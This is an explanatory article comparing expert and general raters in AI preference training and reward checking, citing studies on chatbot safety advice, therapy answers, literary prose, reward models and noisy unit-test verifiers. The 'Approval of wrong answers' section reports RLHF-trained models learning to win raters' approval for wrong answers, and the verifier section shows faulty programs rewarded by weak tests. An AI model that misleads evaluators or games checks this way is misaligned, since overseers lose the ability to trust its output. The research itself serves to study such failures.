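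The researchers rated 74% of Aimee's answers unsafe, the highest share among the four chatbots, and only two perfect. Yet survivors felt most confident about following Aimee's advice, at 2.35 on a scale from 0 to 3, and expected the least difficulty with it. GPT-4o had the lowest share of unsafe answers, at 54%, although the researchers rated it on more questions than the others. The survivors' ranking was not the exact reverse of the experts', since Ruth had both the most inaccurate answers and the lowest confidence score. Length probably contributed to Ruth's low score, because it opens every answer with a standard preamble and drew 41 of the 71 complaints about overwhelming advice.

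Some of the errors would be hard for a user to notice. All four chatbots recommended a virtual private network (VPN) against spyware, hijacked accounts or online harassment, 21 times in total. A VPN hides a person's internet address but does nothing about spyware already on the phone. It is easy to install, so a survivor could follow the advice with complete confidence. A reward model trained on ratings of that confidence might learn to favour the advice.

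But survivors also had relevant knowledge. They raised the fear of provoking their abuser 72 times, and failure to warn about escalation was among the most common safety faults the researchers found. A developer who collected ratings only from specialists would learn which steps work against spyware, but less about which steps a frightened person can take.

### Where therapists and users agreed

Experts and general raters tended to agree when judging answers to mental-health questions. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025) took 90 questions from a public forum where licensed therapists reply. They paired one therapist's reply to each question with an answer from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. Each of 150 ordinary users and 23 licensed therapists rated three pairs for clarity, supportiveness, respect and similar qualities, and nobody told them that models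 had written half the answers. Therapists also rated whether each answer was professionally acceptable.

Both users and therapists rated the model answers higher on every quality for all three models, but the evidence from therapists is much weaker. The researchers tested the therapists' ratings for each of the 18 combinations of model and quality. Only three results, all for Gemini, passed the strict threshold that all the users' results passed.

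The study also does not show that the two groups liked the same answers. Both groups could prefer the model's answer on most questions but disagree about which questions. The 23 therapists rated three pairs each, giving 69 ratings for 90 pairs, so at least 21 pairs had no rating from a therapist.

The agreement may also reflect a shared bias. The models' answers were longer, more positive in tone and more varied in vocabulary than the therapists' replies, which were easier to read and more personal. If both groups favored length or a positive tone regardless of content, using therapists instead of users as raters would not remove that bias. The researchers point out that a poorly rated reply may still have more therapeutic value.

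A high score for the text did not mean that either group wanted to rely on a chatbot for care. When asked where they would rather seek help, 76% of users chose a human therapist, and 70% of therapists said they were extremely unlikely to recommend a language model for the kind of advice given in a therapy session.

### A reversal in creative writing

The widest gap between experts and general raters comes from literary prose, for which no procedure or reference answer exists. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) recruited 28 writers, nearly all from graduate writing programmes in the United States, to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 admired authors. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote passages from the same instructions and the same 20 sample passages for each author. The writers then judged 150 pairs of human and machine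 passages, excluding their own, and 131 college-educated general raters judged the same pairs. Neither group knew which passages came from a machine.

Three experts judged the writing quality of each pair, and the majority preferred the human text in 82.7% of pairs. Five general raters also judged each pair, and the majority preferred the human text in 44.0%. The paper's abstract calls this a preference for machine writing, but its results section calls it no clear preference. The more cautious description is justified, because 150 coin flips would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in six. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), a larger version of the study, used 516 general readers and found a definite but modest preference for the machine text.

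The raters' written reasons help to explain the gap. General raters praised text that flowed and was easy to follow. One of them objected to the "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for long sentences. Experts wrote more about the narrator's perspective, the imagery and the syntax, and they marked passages down for over-explaining. Experts also agreed with one another more. For writing quality, their agreement score was 0.41, where 0 is the level expected by chance, against 0.08 for the general raters in the larger version.

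The researchers then bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books. Each copy learned to reproduce passages from their summaries, without any judgements from raters. After this training, both groups preferred the machine's writing.

| Share choosing the machine text for writing quality | Prompted models | Fine-tuned model |
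|---|---|---|
| Experts, individual verdicts | 27% | 58% |
| Experts, majority of three | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| General readers, individual verdicts (516 readers) | 57% | 70% |
| General raters, majority of five (131 raters) | 56.0% | 68.9% |

The individual figures for prompted models follow from published odds ratios. Chakrabarty and colleagues divided the odds of choosing the machine text by the odds of choosing the human text, which squares the ordinary odds. The experts' ratio of 0.13 therefore means that they chose the machine text 27% of the time. Misreading the ratio as ordinary odds would give 12%.

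Fine-tuning shrank the gap between the groups but did not close it. With 131 general raters, the remaining difference was 6.7 percentage points and not statistically significant, which led Chakrabarty and Dhillon to suggest that even trained writers could no longer tell the texts apart. With 516 readers, the difference was about 12 points and clearly significant, down from about 31 points before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning was not the only change, because the comparison before it covered 50 authors and three models, while the one after it covered 30 authors and one model.

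One explanation for the reversal is that experts had been penalising writing habits that fine-tuning removed. A commercial detector flagged 97% of the prompted texts as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, experts were less likely to choose a text the more machine-like the detector rated it, whereas general readers showed no such aversion. Clichés accounted for about 16% of that effect among the experts before fine-tuning and almost none of it afterwards. The experts' disagreement with the public therefore depended partly on the passages they were comparing, and a developer could not have predicted it from their qualifications.

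The experts did not always apply expert criteria. In later interviews, one writer admitted looking "primarily for just readability" and worried about having favoured the easier passage over the more original one.

### Experts who differ from each other and from themselves

Agreement among experts varies with the task and with how precisely it is defined. The two researchers who rated advice on abuse used a shared codebook and settled on their reference sources before rating. Their agreement was 0.75 for completeness and 0.73 for safety, well above the writers' 0.41. The codebook can't be credited with the whole gap, because the subjects are too different.

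Asking experts to state their standards does not always make their judgements easier to reproduce. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to get a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict the scores nine experts had given to business proposals. Three of the experts worked in language-technology research and six in the IT industry. They scored the proposals on six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness.

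With no information about the expert, the model predicted the exact score between 2% and 34% of the time, depending on the expert. The researchers then adjusted the model's weights for each expert, using a few scored examples and a description of the expert's background. Adding the expert's own written criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine experts, by as much as 13 percentage points, raised it for one and left it unchanged for one. When the researchers added the expert's explanations of sample scores as well as the criteria, accuracy was also lower for seven experts than it had been without either.

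One interpretation is that much of an expert's judgement rests on experience that the expert cannot put into words. The researchers also suggest that some of the experts' descriptions of their criteria may be rationalisations, because the experts gave them after scoring. A third possibility is that a small model with one particular editing method makes poor use of written criteria, and a larger model might do better. Accuracy also varied with the kind of judgement, averaging 36% for technical validity and 4% for innovativeness across experts and stages of editing. A reader can hardly assess innovativeness from the proposal alone.

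About three months later, the researchers asked experts to score some proposals again. 37.5% of the scores were the same, and the rest had changed by one point. These percentages would fit a sample as small as eight, so the exact figure means little. Still, the changes complicate the idea of a correct prediction, because a model that reproduced every original score would have matched the same experts' second scores only 37.5% of the time.

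### Inconsistent raters and the majority verdict

General raters can be far less stable than that. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for cases in which one person had rated the same or nearly the same content more than once. In one dataset, a rater scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In another, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. One gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request in different words. Across pairs of prompts with equivalent meanings, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

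In the harm data, such errors did not cancel out. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. This explains why dropping the most inconsistent raters reversed 18.6% of the majority verdicts. A developer who filters raters this way would also make the reward model stricter, perhaps unintentionally.

The stricter verdicts are not necessarily the right ones. A rater who finds nearly everything extremely harmful will look consistent because their ratings have little room to vary. This ceiling may explain part of the link between consistency and severity. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

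Hiring different raters may not fix the inconsistency either. The raters' demographics, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency. The data include no separate group of subject specialists, so they cannot show whether experts would be more consistent. The business experts' repeat scores are a reason not to assume that experts would be.

### From a rating gap to a trained model

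The creative-writing results illustrate how much a change of majority can matter in training. If a model starts out writing in two styles equally often, one like the prompted machine text and the other like the human writers' text, and a reward model reproduces one group's preferences exactly, then with a KL weight of 0.1 the odds rule raises the raters' odds to the tenth power. The general readers' 57% preference would become odds of about 20 to 1 for the machine style, even though 150 pairs were too few to establish that preference. The experts' preferences would produce odds of about 27,000 to 1 for the human style.

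After fine-tuning, the same calculation gives odds of about 23 to 1 in favor of the machine text using the experts' judgments, and 4,700 to 1 using the general readers'. The groups still differ, but training on either group's judgments would produce a model that nearly always writes in the fine-tuned style.

As before, the calculation assumes that a reward model would learn the feature that influenced the raters, rather than something that accompanies it, such as length. The pairs in the writing and mental-health studies also differ from most training data because they compared people's text with a model's, whereas developers usually compare two model-written answers, as in the 209-pair study. Experts who prefer a novelist's paragraph to a chatbot's may have only a weak preference between paragraphs from two chatbots.

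A small gap between expert and general ratings can still have a large effect, because training changes the answers. Suppose one answer in 200 recommends a VPN against spyware, and users like this advice while experts reject it. The two groups' average ratings would hardly differ. But a policy trained on the users' ratings could learn to recommend VPNs in every answer about spyware, just as a policy trained to write programs can learn to write ones with bugs that its raters overlook. A change in the answers can also close a large gap. Most of the writers' aversion to machine prose disappeared once the clichés were gone.

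Rating studies are therefore most useful for deciding which training experiments are worth running. The best candidates are tasks on which experts and general raters prefer opposite answers, or on which one group misses a dangerous error. After training, known results and unit tests can show which group produced the better model for mathematics and programming, but no independent standard can settle this for prose or emotional support.

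## Training on expert and general preferences for mathematics and programming

A direct test would train one model on experts' judgements and another on general raters', then check both against known answers. Wang and colleagues did part of this with the 2025 NVIDIA dataset. They trained separate reward models on the judgements of its general raters, its science and mathematics specialists (the STEM group) and its software engineers, but did not train a policy on each group's judgements. Older experiments did train policies, but on whole datasets that differ in far more than who judged the answers.

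### Reward models trained on one group at a time

All the reward models started from Meta's language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Wang and colleagues tested them on two benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which consist of pairs of answers, one correct and one incorrect. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the correct answer the higher score, so guessing would give 50%. The counts below include ties, which the researchers left out of training.

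| Raters | Comparisons | RM-Bench mathematics | RM-Bench code | JudgeBench mathematics | JudgeBench code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 79.8% | 63.1% | 82.1% | 59.5% |
| STEM | 4,918 | 79.9% | 68.5% | 75.0% | 66.7% |
| Software engineers | 8,857 | 71.4% | 65.5% | 83.9% | 54.8% |

The JudgeBench percentages are based on only 56 mathematics pairs and 42 coding pairs, so they are very uncertain. The engineers' reward model got 23 of the coding pairs right, two fewer than the general raters' model and five fewer than the STEM model. Random guessing would get at least 23 right about a third of the time. In mathematics, the best and worst models are five pairs apart.

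The general and STEM groups are the most closely matched. In mathematics, their reward models tied on RM-Bench, and the general raters' model judged four more pairs correctly on JudgeBench. A degree brought no visible advantage in total, but the STEM group supplied only about a quarter as many comparisons. Each of its judgements may have been more informative. Scientific prompts may also be better training for mathematics, whoever judges them, or extra comparisons may soon stop helping. The general raters' model performed best after 100 training steps of 128 comparisons each, before it had been trained on the whole dataset.

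Small gaps deserve little weight. Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates for each reward model and evaluated it at several points during training, so some of the differences may reflect which version of each model they picked.

### Why engineers' judgements produced a weak judge of code

Surprisingly, the reward model trained on STEM raters' preferences beat the one trained on software engineers' preferences on both code benchmarks. Wang and colleagues suspect that the engineers judged code by different standards from those used in the benchmarks. Both benchmarks measure only whether the code is correct, and the correct solutions in RM-Bench often lack comments, as competition entries do. The engineers' guidelines also covered comments and style. For example, an engineer might compare a program that sorts a list of dates correctly in ten uncommented lines with a neatly documented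 one that fails when two dates are equal. An engineer who misses the fault, or thinks it minor, has good reason to choose the second program. A reward model trained on many such choices may learn to give higher scores to answers with comments and explanations.

RM-Bench can be used to check this because it presents answers in plain, longer and more heavily formatted versions. A pair is easy if the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted, and hard if the wrong answer is. The accuracies below cover all of RM-Bench's subjects, including chat and safety.

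| Raters | Extra length of the answers they chose | Accuracy on easy pairs | Accuracy on hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 8.7% | 90.4% | 67.5% |
| STEM | 10.6% | 90.6% | 70.1% |
| Software engineers | 19.4% | 94.0% | 52.2% |
| Fluent in another language | 3.6% | 86.5% | 80.0% |

The engineers' model was the most accurate of the four when the correct answer looked more elaborate, but barely better than guessing when the wrong answer did. This fits the explanation, although an answer can also be longer for a good reason, such as containing a complete program instead of a fragment. The preference for length arose even though the written guidelines told raters that length should rarely decide a comparison and that they should lean towards the shorter answer in a tie.

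The raters' written reasons show the same pattern, but more weakly. Wang and colleagues searched them for words related to correctness, such as "accurate" or "missing", and found at least one in 62.4% of the STEM group's reasons and 55.1% of the engineers'. Words about length or detail appeared in 33.5% of the STEM group's reasons and 38.0% of the engineers'. A keyword search is a crude measure, but the engineers wrote slightly longer reasons than the STEM group, so length does not explain why they mentioned correctness less often.

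The model trained on the STEM raters' choices judged code best of the three, which is also surprising because the guidelines required both STEM and general raters to skip any task that involved more than trivial code, so the STEM raters had judged almost none. Llama had already learned a good deal about programming, and training on the STEM raters' choices may have taught it to reward correct answers in general, including in code.

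The engineers judged about half as many comparisons as the general raters, and on older prompts. Either difference could have affected the results, but a shortage of comparisons is unlikely to be the main problem, because the STEM group did better with fewer.

The reward model trained on 8,063 comparisons from raters who qualified by fluency in another language scored 82.4% on RM-Bench mathematics, the highest of the four groups' models, and 66.8% on code, second only to the STEM model. These raters had the weakest preference for long answers, which seems to have helped more on this benchmark than a degree or a career in software. However, they worked for a different vendor and may have had easier prompts, which complicates the comparison.

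The experiments described here do not show that software engineers are poor judges of code. None of them gave every group the same pairs and the same instruction, such as choosing the program more likely to pass its tests, and then trained a policy on each group's judgements.

### Mixing the groups, and judges that reason

Developers would normally combine the groups. A reward model trained on all four scored 82.7% on RM-Bench mathematics and 66.1% on code. Leaving out the STEM group lowered the mathematics score to 75.8%, and leaving out the general raters lowered it to 74.1%. Leaving out the engineers hardly changed the mathematics score and raised the code score to 68.4%.

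Removing the STEM judgements lowered the mathematics score almost as much as removing the larger set of general ones, but this does not establish that each STEM judgement contributed much more, because the groups' contributions do not add up in any simple way. Training on the STEM group's judgements alone gave 79.9%, while combining them with the engineers' and the multilingual raters' gave 74.1%. The mixture with the best scores, 84.5% in mathematics and 69.3% in code, included the engineers' judgements but not the multilingual raters'.

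The choice of starting model mattered more than any of these combinations. Wang and colleagues also trained generative reward models, which write a critique of the answers before scoring them. One trained from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on all four groups' judgements scored 70.8% in mathematics and 61.0% in code on RM-Bench. The scores rose to 91.4% and 75.0% when they used the same data to train a smaller descendant of that model, with 49 billion parameters, that NVIDIA had already trained to reason through problems.

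With the reasoning model, the raters made little difference. It scored 91.2% in mathematics and 73.9% in code when trained on NVIDIA's 2024 dataset, which was smaller and left out programming prompts, and 92.7% and 74.7% when trained on the 2025 judgements of general raters, STEM raters and engineers. Conventional reward models trained on the same two datasets differed by 10.4 points in mathematics and 5.6 in code. A reward model that can work through an integral or trace a program depends less on raters' judgements of which answer is right. However, a generative reward model needs more than 100 times as much computation per score than a conventional one, which makes it expensive to use throughout a policy's training.

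### Policies trained with the reward models

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with three conventional reward models, using a KL weight of 0.01. They trained the first, which they call the English reward model, on combined feedback from the general raters, the STEM group and the engineers. They trained the second only on feedback from the multilingual group, and the third on the 2024 dataset. They tested the resulting models on collections of realistic user requests, including Arena Hard and WildBench.

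| Reward model used in training | Arena Hard | WildBench coding | WildBench data analysis and mathematics | Average length on WildBench, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 62.4 | 51.7 | 48.2 | 3,790 |
| English: general, STEM and engineers | 87.0 | 62.0 | 52.5 | 13,133 |
| Multilingual | 69.8 | 54.7 | 50.8 | 3,607 |
| 2024 dataset | 80.7 | 57.6 | 53.4 | 4,154 |

The policy trained with the English reward model gained most in coding, but in data analysis and mathematics it finished slightly behind the one trained with the 2024 data. General raters supplied 58% of the English reward model's comparisons, so the policy's success cannot be credited to the experts, and no policy learned from expert judgements alone. The policies also differed in their prompts, which came from each reward model's own dataset, and in training length, which was 430 steps with the English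 reward model and about 100 with each of the others.

The scores also come mostly from language models acting as judges, not from answer keys or unit tests. If these judges favor longer answers, as the raters did, some of the higher scores may reflect length rather than quality. The policy trained with the English reward model wrote answers about three and a half times as long as before, although the raters had chosen answers that were on average only 9% to 19% longer than the ones they rejected. Theory predicts this kind of exaggeration when the KL weight is small. Length cannot explain every gain, since the policy trained with the 2024 data improved by 5.9 points in coding while its answers grew by only 10%.

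One published example is a request for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music in plain text. The starting model wrote a tune and explained it in a few paragraphs. After training with the English reward model, it added an introduction to the notation, a list of software and five tips on composing. Wang and colleagues suggest that general raters, most of whom had probably never seen the notation, may have preferred answers suited to beginners. A folk musician would have less use for the extra material. If Wang and colleagues are right, the raters' lack of expertise affected how the trained model writes, but the coding and mathematics scores would not measure this effect.

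### The 2024 comparison of 14 datasets

In earlier experiments, Ivison and colleagues trained policies on 14 preference datasets from very different sources and reported scores for separate skills. They measured factuality with exam-style questions, reasoning with school mathematics problems and other puzzles, and coding by running the model's programs. Across eight of the datasets, the scores were only loosely related to the raters' knowledge.

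| Preference data | Who judged | Comparisons | Factuality | Reasoning | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 55.4 | 47.8 | 45.1 |
| StackExchange | Users of question-and-answer sites | 500,000 | 55.7 | 46.8 | 39.6 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | Website visitors | 20,465 | 55.4 | 50.2 | 45.9 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Website visitors | 34,269 | 55.7 | 50.4 | 37.7 |
| HelpSteer | Trained generalists | 9,270 | 55.2 | 48.2 | 46.5 |
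| PRM800K | People checking mathematics solutions step by step | 6,949 | 55.3 | 49.7 | 46.6 |
| AlpacaFarm, human | Crowdworkers | 9,686 | 55.3 | 47.6 | 43.3 |
| AlpacaFarm, GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 19,465 | 55.3 | 49.1 | 43.4 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 55.3 | 50.9 | 45.9 |

Programmers answer one another's questions on StackExchange sites, so many of the voters presumably know the subject, but the coding score still fell by 5.5 points. Votes depend on more than correctness, since an early answer can get more votes than a better one posted later. The training method also played a part. When Ivison and colleagues cut the data to 60,908 comparisons and used PPO instead of DPO, the coding score was 46.4, slightly above the starting model's.

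Training on public votes from Chatbot Arena raised reasoning scores at least as much as training on PRM800K, whose raters checked mathematics solutions line by line. There were three to five times as many votes, which may have compensated for less careful judgement. Website visitors supplied both Chatbot Arena datasets, but the resulting coding scores differ by 8.2 points, a wider gap than between most pairs of datasets with different kinds of rater. The prompts, answers and number of comparisons can evidently matter more than who the raters are.

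The two AlpacaFarm datasets, which come from the same project, come closest to isolating the effect of changing the rater, although one has twice as many comparisons and the alternative to crowdworkers is GPT-4, not an expert. The reasoning score was 1.5 points higher with GPT-4's judgements than with crowdworkers', and the coding score was the same. Changing how judgements were combined had an effect of similar size in UltraFeedback, which has GPT-4's overall score for each answer and separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness. Choosing the better answer by the average of the separate scores, as in the table, gave a reasoning score 2.1 points higher and a coding score 0.6 points lower than choosing it by the overall score.

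A further experiment suggests that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to the performance of the policy trained with it. Ivison and colleagues trained one 13-billion-parameter reward model on UltraFeedback and another on a mixture that added five datasets, including StackExchange, HelpSteer and PRM800K. The mixture raised accuracy on RewardBench, an older test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8. But the policy trained with the mixed reward model solved 51.0% of the school mathematics problems, compared with 53.0% for the policy trained with the UltraFeedback one. With 70-billion-parameter reward models, the figures were 51.5% for the mixture and 58.0% for UltraFeedback. Enlarging the UltraFeedback reward model therefore improved mathematics by five points without any new judgements, while adding data from people who had checked mathematics did not help. The accuracies of the NVIDIA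 reward models may be equally poor guides to the performance of policies trained with them.

Factuality stayed within one point of the starting model's score with all 14 datasets. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) similarly reports that GPT-4 averaged about 74% on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams both before and after training on human feedback. Preference training seems to add little knowledge of the kind such questions test, but it can still change how a model approaches a problem. Ivison and colleagues noticed that models trained with PPO were far more likely than those trained with DPO to write out their reasoning step by step, which may be why the PPO models did better at mathematics.

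### Datasets with more mathematics and code

Later datasets had larger effects. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared five preference datasets under the same training settings, mainly on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the Llama model scored 12.1% before preference training and 22.7% after training on TuluDPO, a broad mixture of tasks. The Qwen model's score rose from 36.2% to 43.1%.

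Training on HelpSteer, whose ratings come from trained human raters, brought smaller gains on MATH, to 14.9% and 37.7%. On HumanEval+, which runs a model's programs against an extended set of tests, the Llama model fell from 43.3% to 42.9% and the Qwen model rose from 55.9% to 56.0%. These results can't be attributed to the human raters alone, because HelpSteer is small, about half of its prompts ask for information, and a language model that graded the prompts rated 35% of them average or worse. The researchers also turned HelpSteer's ratings into preferences by comparing average scores, which can pick a winner between two nearly identical answers.

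Code-Preference-Pairs, a code-only dataset, produced the best code results, raising HumanEval+ scores to 50.6% for Llama and 65.5% for Qwen. It did little for mathematics, and it lowered Llama's score on a scientific reasoning test from 55.0% to 45.1%. The rejected programs in this dataset often have plain faults, such as syntax errors or missing features. Models may learn more easily from a clear difference between working and broken programs than from an engineer's balance of correctness, comments and style, but the dataset also differs from the others in subject, which could explain its results.

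A larger share of mathematics problems in a dataset did not always lead to better results. Mathematics problems made up 29% of the ORPO dataset and 17% of TuluDPO. Djuhera and colleagues describe TuluDPO as stronger in mathematics and suggest that the total number or quality of its examples mattered more than their share. However, their scores show this advantage only on MATH. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, both models scored higher when trained on ORPO. Llama, for instance, scored 82.0% with ORPO and 79.5% with TuluDPO.

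They also checked the preferences with a separate reward model, which agreed with the recorded choice in only 70% to 80% of comparisons in every dataset except the code dataset. The reward model makes mistakes and has its own preferences, so the disagreements don't measure the raters' error rate.

### Approval of wrong answers

The comparisons so far measure only correctness. A model can also learn to produce wrong answers that raters accept, so that approval rises but correctness does not. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured both approval and correctness before and after training, on two tasks with known answers. In QuALITY, the model reads a story of about 5,000 tokens, chooses between two answers to a question about it and argues for its choice. In APPS, the model writes a program, which counts as correct if it passes all of the task's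 unit tests (34 on average).

For QuALITY, the researchers trained one policy with a reward model built from people's judgements of similar arguments, and another with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements of programs to do the same for APPS. Instead, they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest unit tests, because raters in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests of their own. This reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, close to the correlation of 0.63 between raters.

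People then judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from the model before or after training. For QuALITY, 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per answer. For APPS, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run it on test cases they wrote. Approval rose in all three experiments, while correctness barely changed. The last two columns cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

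| Task and training reward | Rise in approval, in points | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| QuALITY, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues did not compare raters of different ability, which they acknowledge as a limitation. The increase occurred even though the students knew how to program, but professional engineers, or the same students with an hour per program, might have caught more faults.

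A re-examination of the experiment's code casts doubt on how far these rates apply to ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the software cut the QuALITY stories so short that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models never saw the stories. Without the necessary information, a policy cannot learn to answer correctly, and a reward model that sees only the argument can reward little except how convincing it sounds. About a third of the APPS prompts were also cut off, and the limit on program length may have encouraged dense code that people found harder to check.

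Chandna and colleagues reran the version with Chatbot Arena votes, using a newer Llama model that reasoned before answering, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, compared with about 50% throughout the original experiment. When they restored the shortened stories but kept the other changes, the model learned little, although accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains most of the difference in accuracy, and the newer model or its reasoning probably contributed to the rest. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, so it is unknown how many wrong answers people would approve after training without these faults. The rerun is also relevant to rater expertise, because judgements by ordinary website visitors on unrelated prompts were enough to improve accuracy by 23 points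 once the reward model was given the full story.

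## Automatic checking of mathematics and code, and what errors in it cost

The students in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment approved many wrong programs that looked right. A unit test runs the program, so a convincing explanation does not affect the result. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces both the rater and the reward model with such checks. In mathematics, a checker compares the final answer with an answer key, and in programming it runs the tests. GRPO, described earlier, then reinforces the solutions that scored above their group's average.

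### A group of eight programs

Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list. The policy writes eight programs, of which three are correct. The rewards are three 1s and five 0s, with a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of 0.484. Each correct program gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29, and each wrong one gets −0.77.

If none of the tests uses a list with repeated numbers, a program that returns 9 for the list 9, 9, 4 passes, so four of the eight programs have a reward of 1. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1 for a pass and −1 for a failure. The faulty program's advantage rises from −0.77 to +1, so training will make that program more common. Training also reinforces the three correct programs less than before.

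A checker can also reject a correct program, for instance because the program timed out on a busy machine. The two programs that pass then get +1.73 each, while the rejected program gets −0.58, the same as the five wrong ones.

If a model solves a programming problem 1% of the time, 92% of its groups of eight attempts will contain no correct program. The model learns nothing from those groups because all their advantages are zero. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) predict in *Rate or Fate?* that progress is fastest on problems the model solves about half the time. They also point out that this kind of training cannot strengthen a solution the model never produces.

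### Gains from checked answers

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, trained four small models on mathematics problems. They compared a rule-based checker, a language model acting as judge, and two variants in which a small language model rechecked answers the rules had rejected. The figures are average percentages of problems solved on six mathematics benchmarks.

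| Model | Before training | Rule-based checker | Language-model judge | Rules plus rechecking | Rechecking plus correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, training with the rule-based checker raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 52.0% to 78.9%. In the preference experiments by Djuhera and colleagues, a Qwen model of that size gained about seven points at best on the related MATH benchmark. This suggests that training with a checker improves mathematics more than training on preferences does, but the two projects started from different models and neither tried both methods on the same model.

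The judge column gives a closer comparison because only the source of the reward changed. Training on the judge's fallible opinion of each answer produced worse results than training on a mechanical check for all four models, and it left the Llama model worse than before training.

### False passes and false failures

Rule-based checkers make mistakes too. A checker that compares strings will reject 1/e² − 1/6 if the answer key has (6 − e²)/(6e²), although the two are equal. Cai and colleagues cite an analysis in which 38% of the answers a rule-based checker rejected were correct. Language-model judges tend instead to accept wrong answers. The same paper cites tests in which judges accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that opened with a promise to solve the problem step by step.

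Rad and colleagues combine both kinds of error in one number, J, which is the share of correct solutions that pass minus the share of wrong solutions that pass. If both errors occur at the same rate p, J equals the 1 − 2p of the earlier theory. They predict that a model improves whenever J is above 0 and gets worse whenever it is below. A smaller positive J would slow training without changing the final result, so a model trained with a J of 0.5 would need about twice as many steps as one trained with a J of 1.

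In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the checker's verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the test problems on the first attempt.

| J | Wrong programs passed | Correct programs failed | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
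| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change fits the prediction, and the collapse at −0.1 is large for such a small change in J. It is less certain that noise affects only the speed of learning. The runs stopped after two passes through the problems, when the models trained with noise were still behind, so it is unclear whether they would have caught up.

The two checkers with a J of 0.3 also gave slightly different results, with false passes doing more damage than false failures. One possible reason is that the formula for advantages divides by the standard deviation, which is small when few programs pass, so each pass gets a larger advantage. If every problem started with a 12.8% success rate, the average gap in advantage between correct and wrong programs would be about a quarter larger under the strict checker than under the lenient one.

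### Flipped test results on MBPP

Plesner and colleagues varied which test results were wrong. They trained Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B on 374 short Python problems from the MBPP collection and tested them on 90 others. Each problem has three unit tests, so a group of 16 programs produces a grid of 48 results. They flipped a tenth of these results on average, in four patterns. The scores are the highest average share of tests passed at any point in training, including a small penalty for answers without code.

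| What one error flips | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (correct rewards) | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| One test result for one program | 0.854 | 0.875 |
| All three results for one program | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| One test's results for all 16 programs | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| Every result for all 16 programs | 0.891 | 0.900 |

Errors shared by the whole group of programs did less harm than errors that affected one program at a time. This would be expected if errors matter mainly when they change which programs look better than others in the group. However, most of these scores come from only one or two runs.

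The researchers tested more error rates for flipping every result in a group than for other patterns. They gave less weight to the best scores, which favour runs with more chances to do well, and averaged two evaluations from late in training. The results for Qwen3 8B, which scored 0.487 before training, were as follows.

| Groups flipped | Runs | Late score | Difference from correct rewards, in points | 95% confidence interval |
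|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.890 | – | – |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
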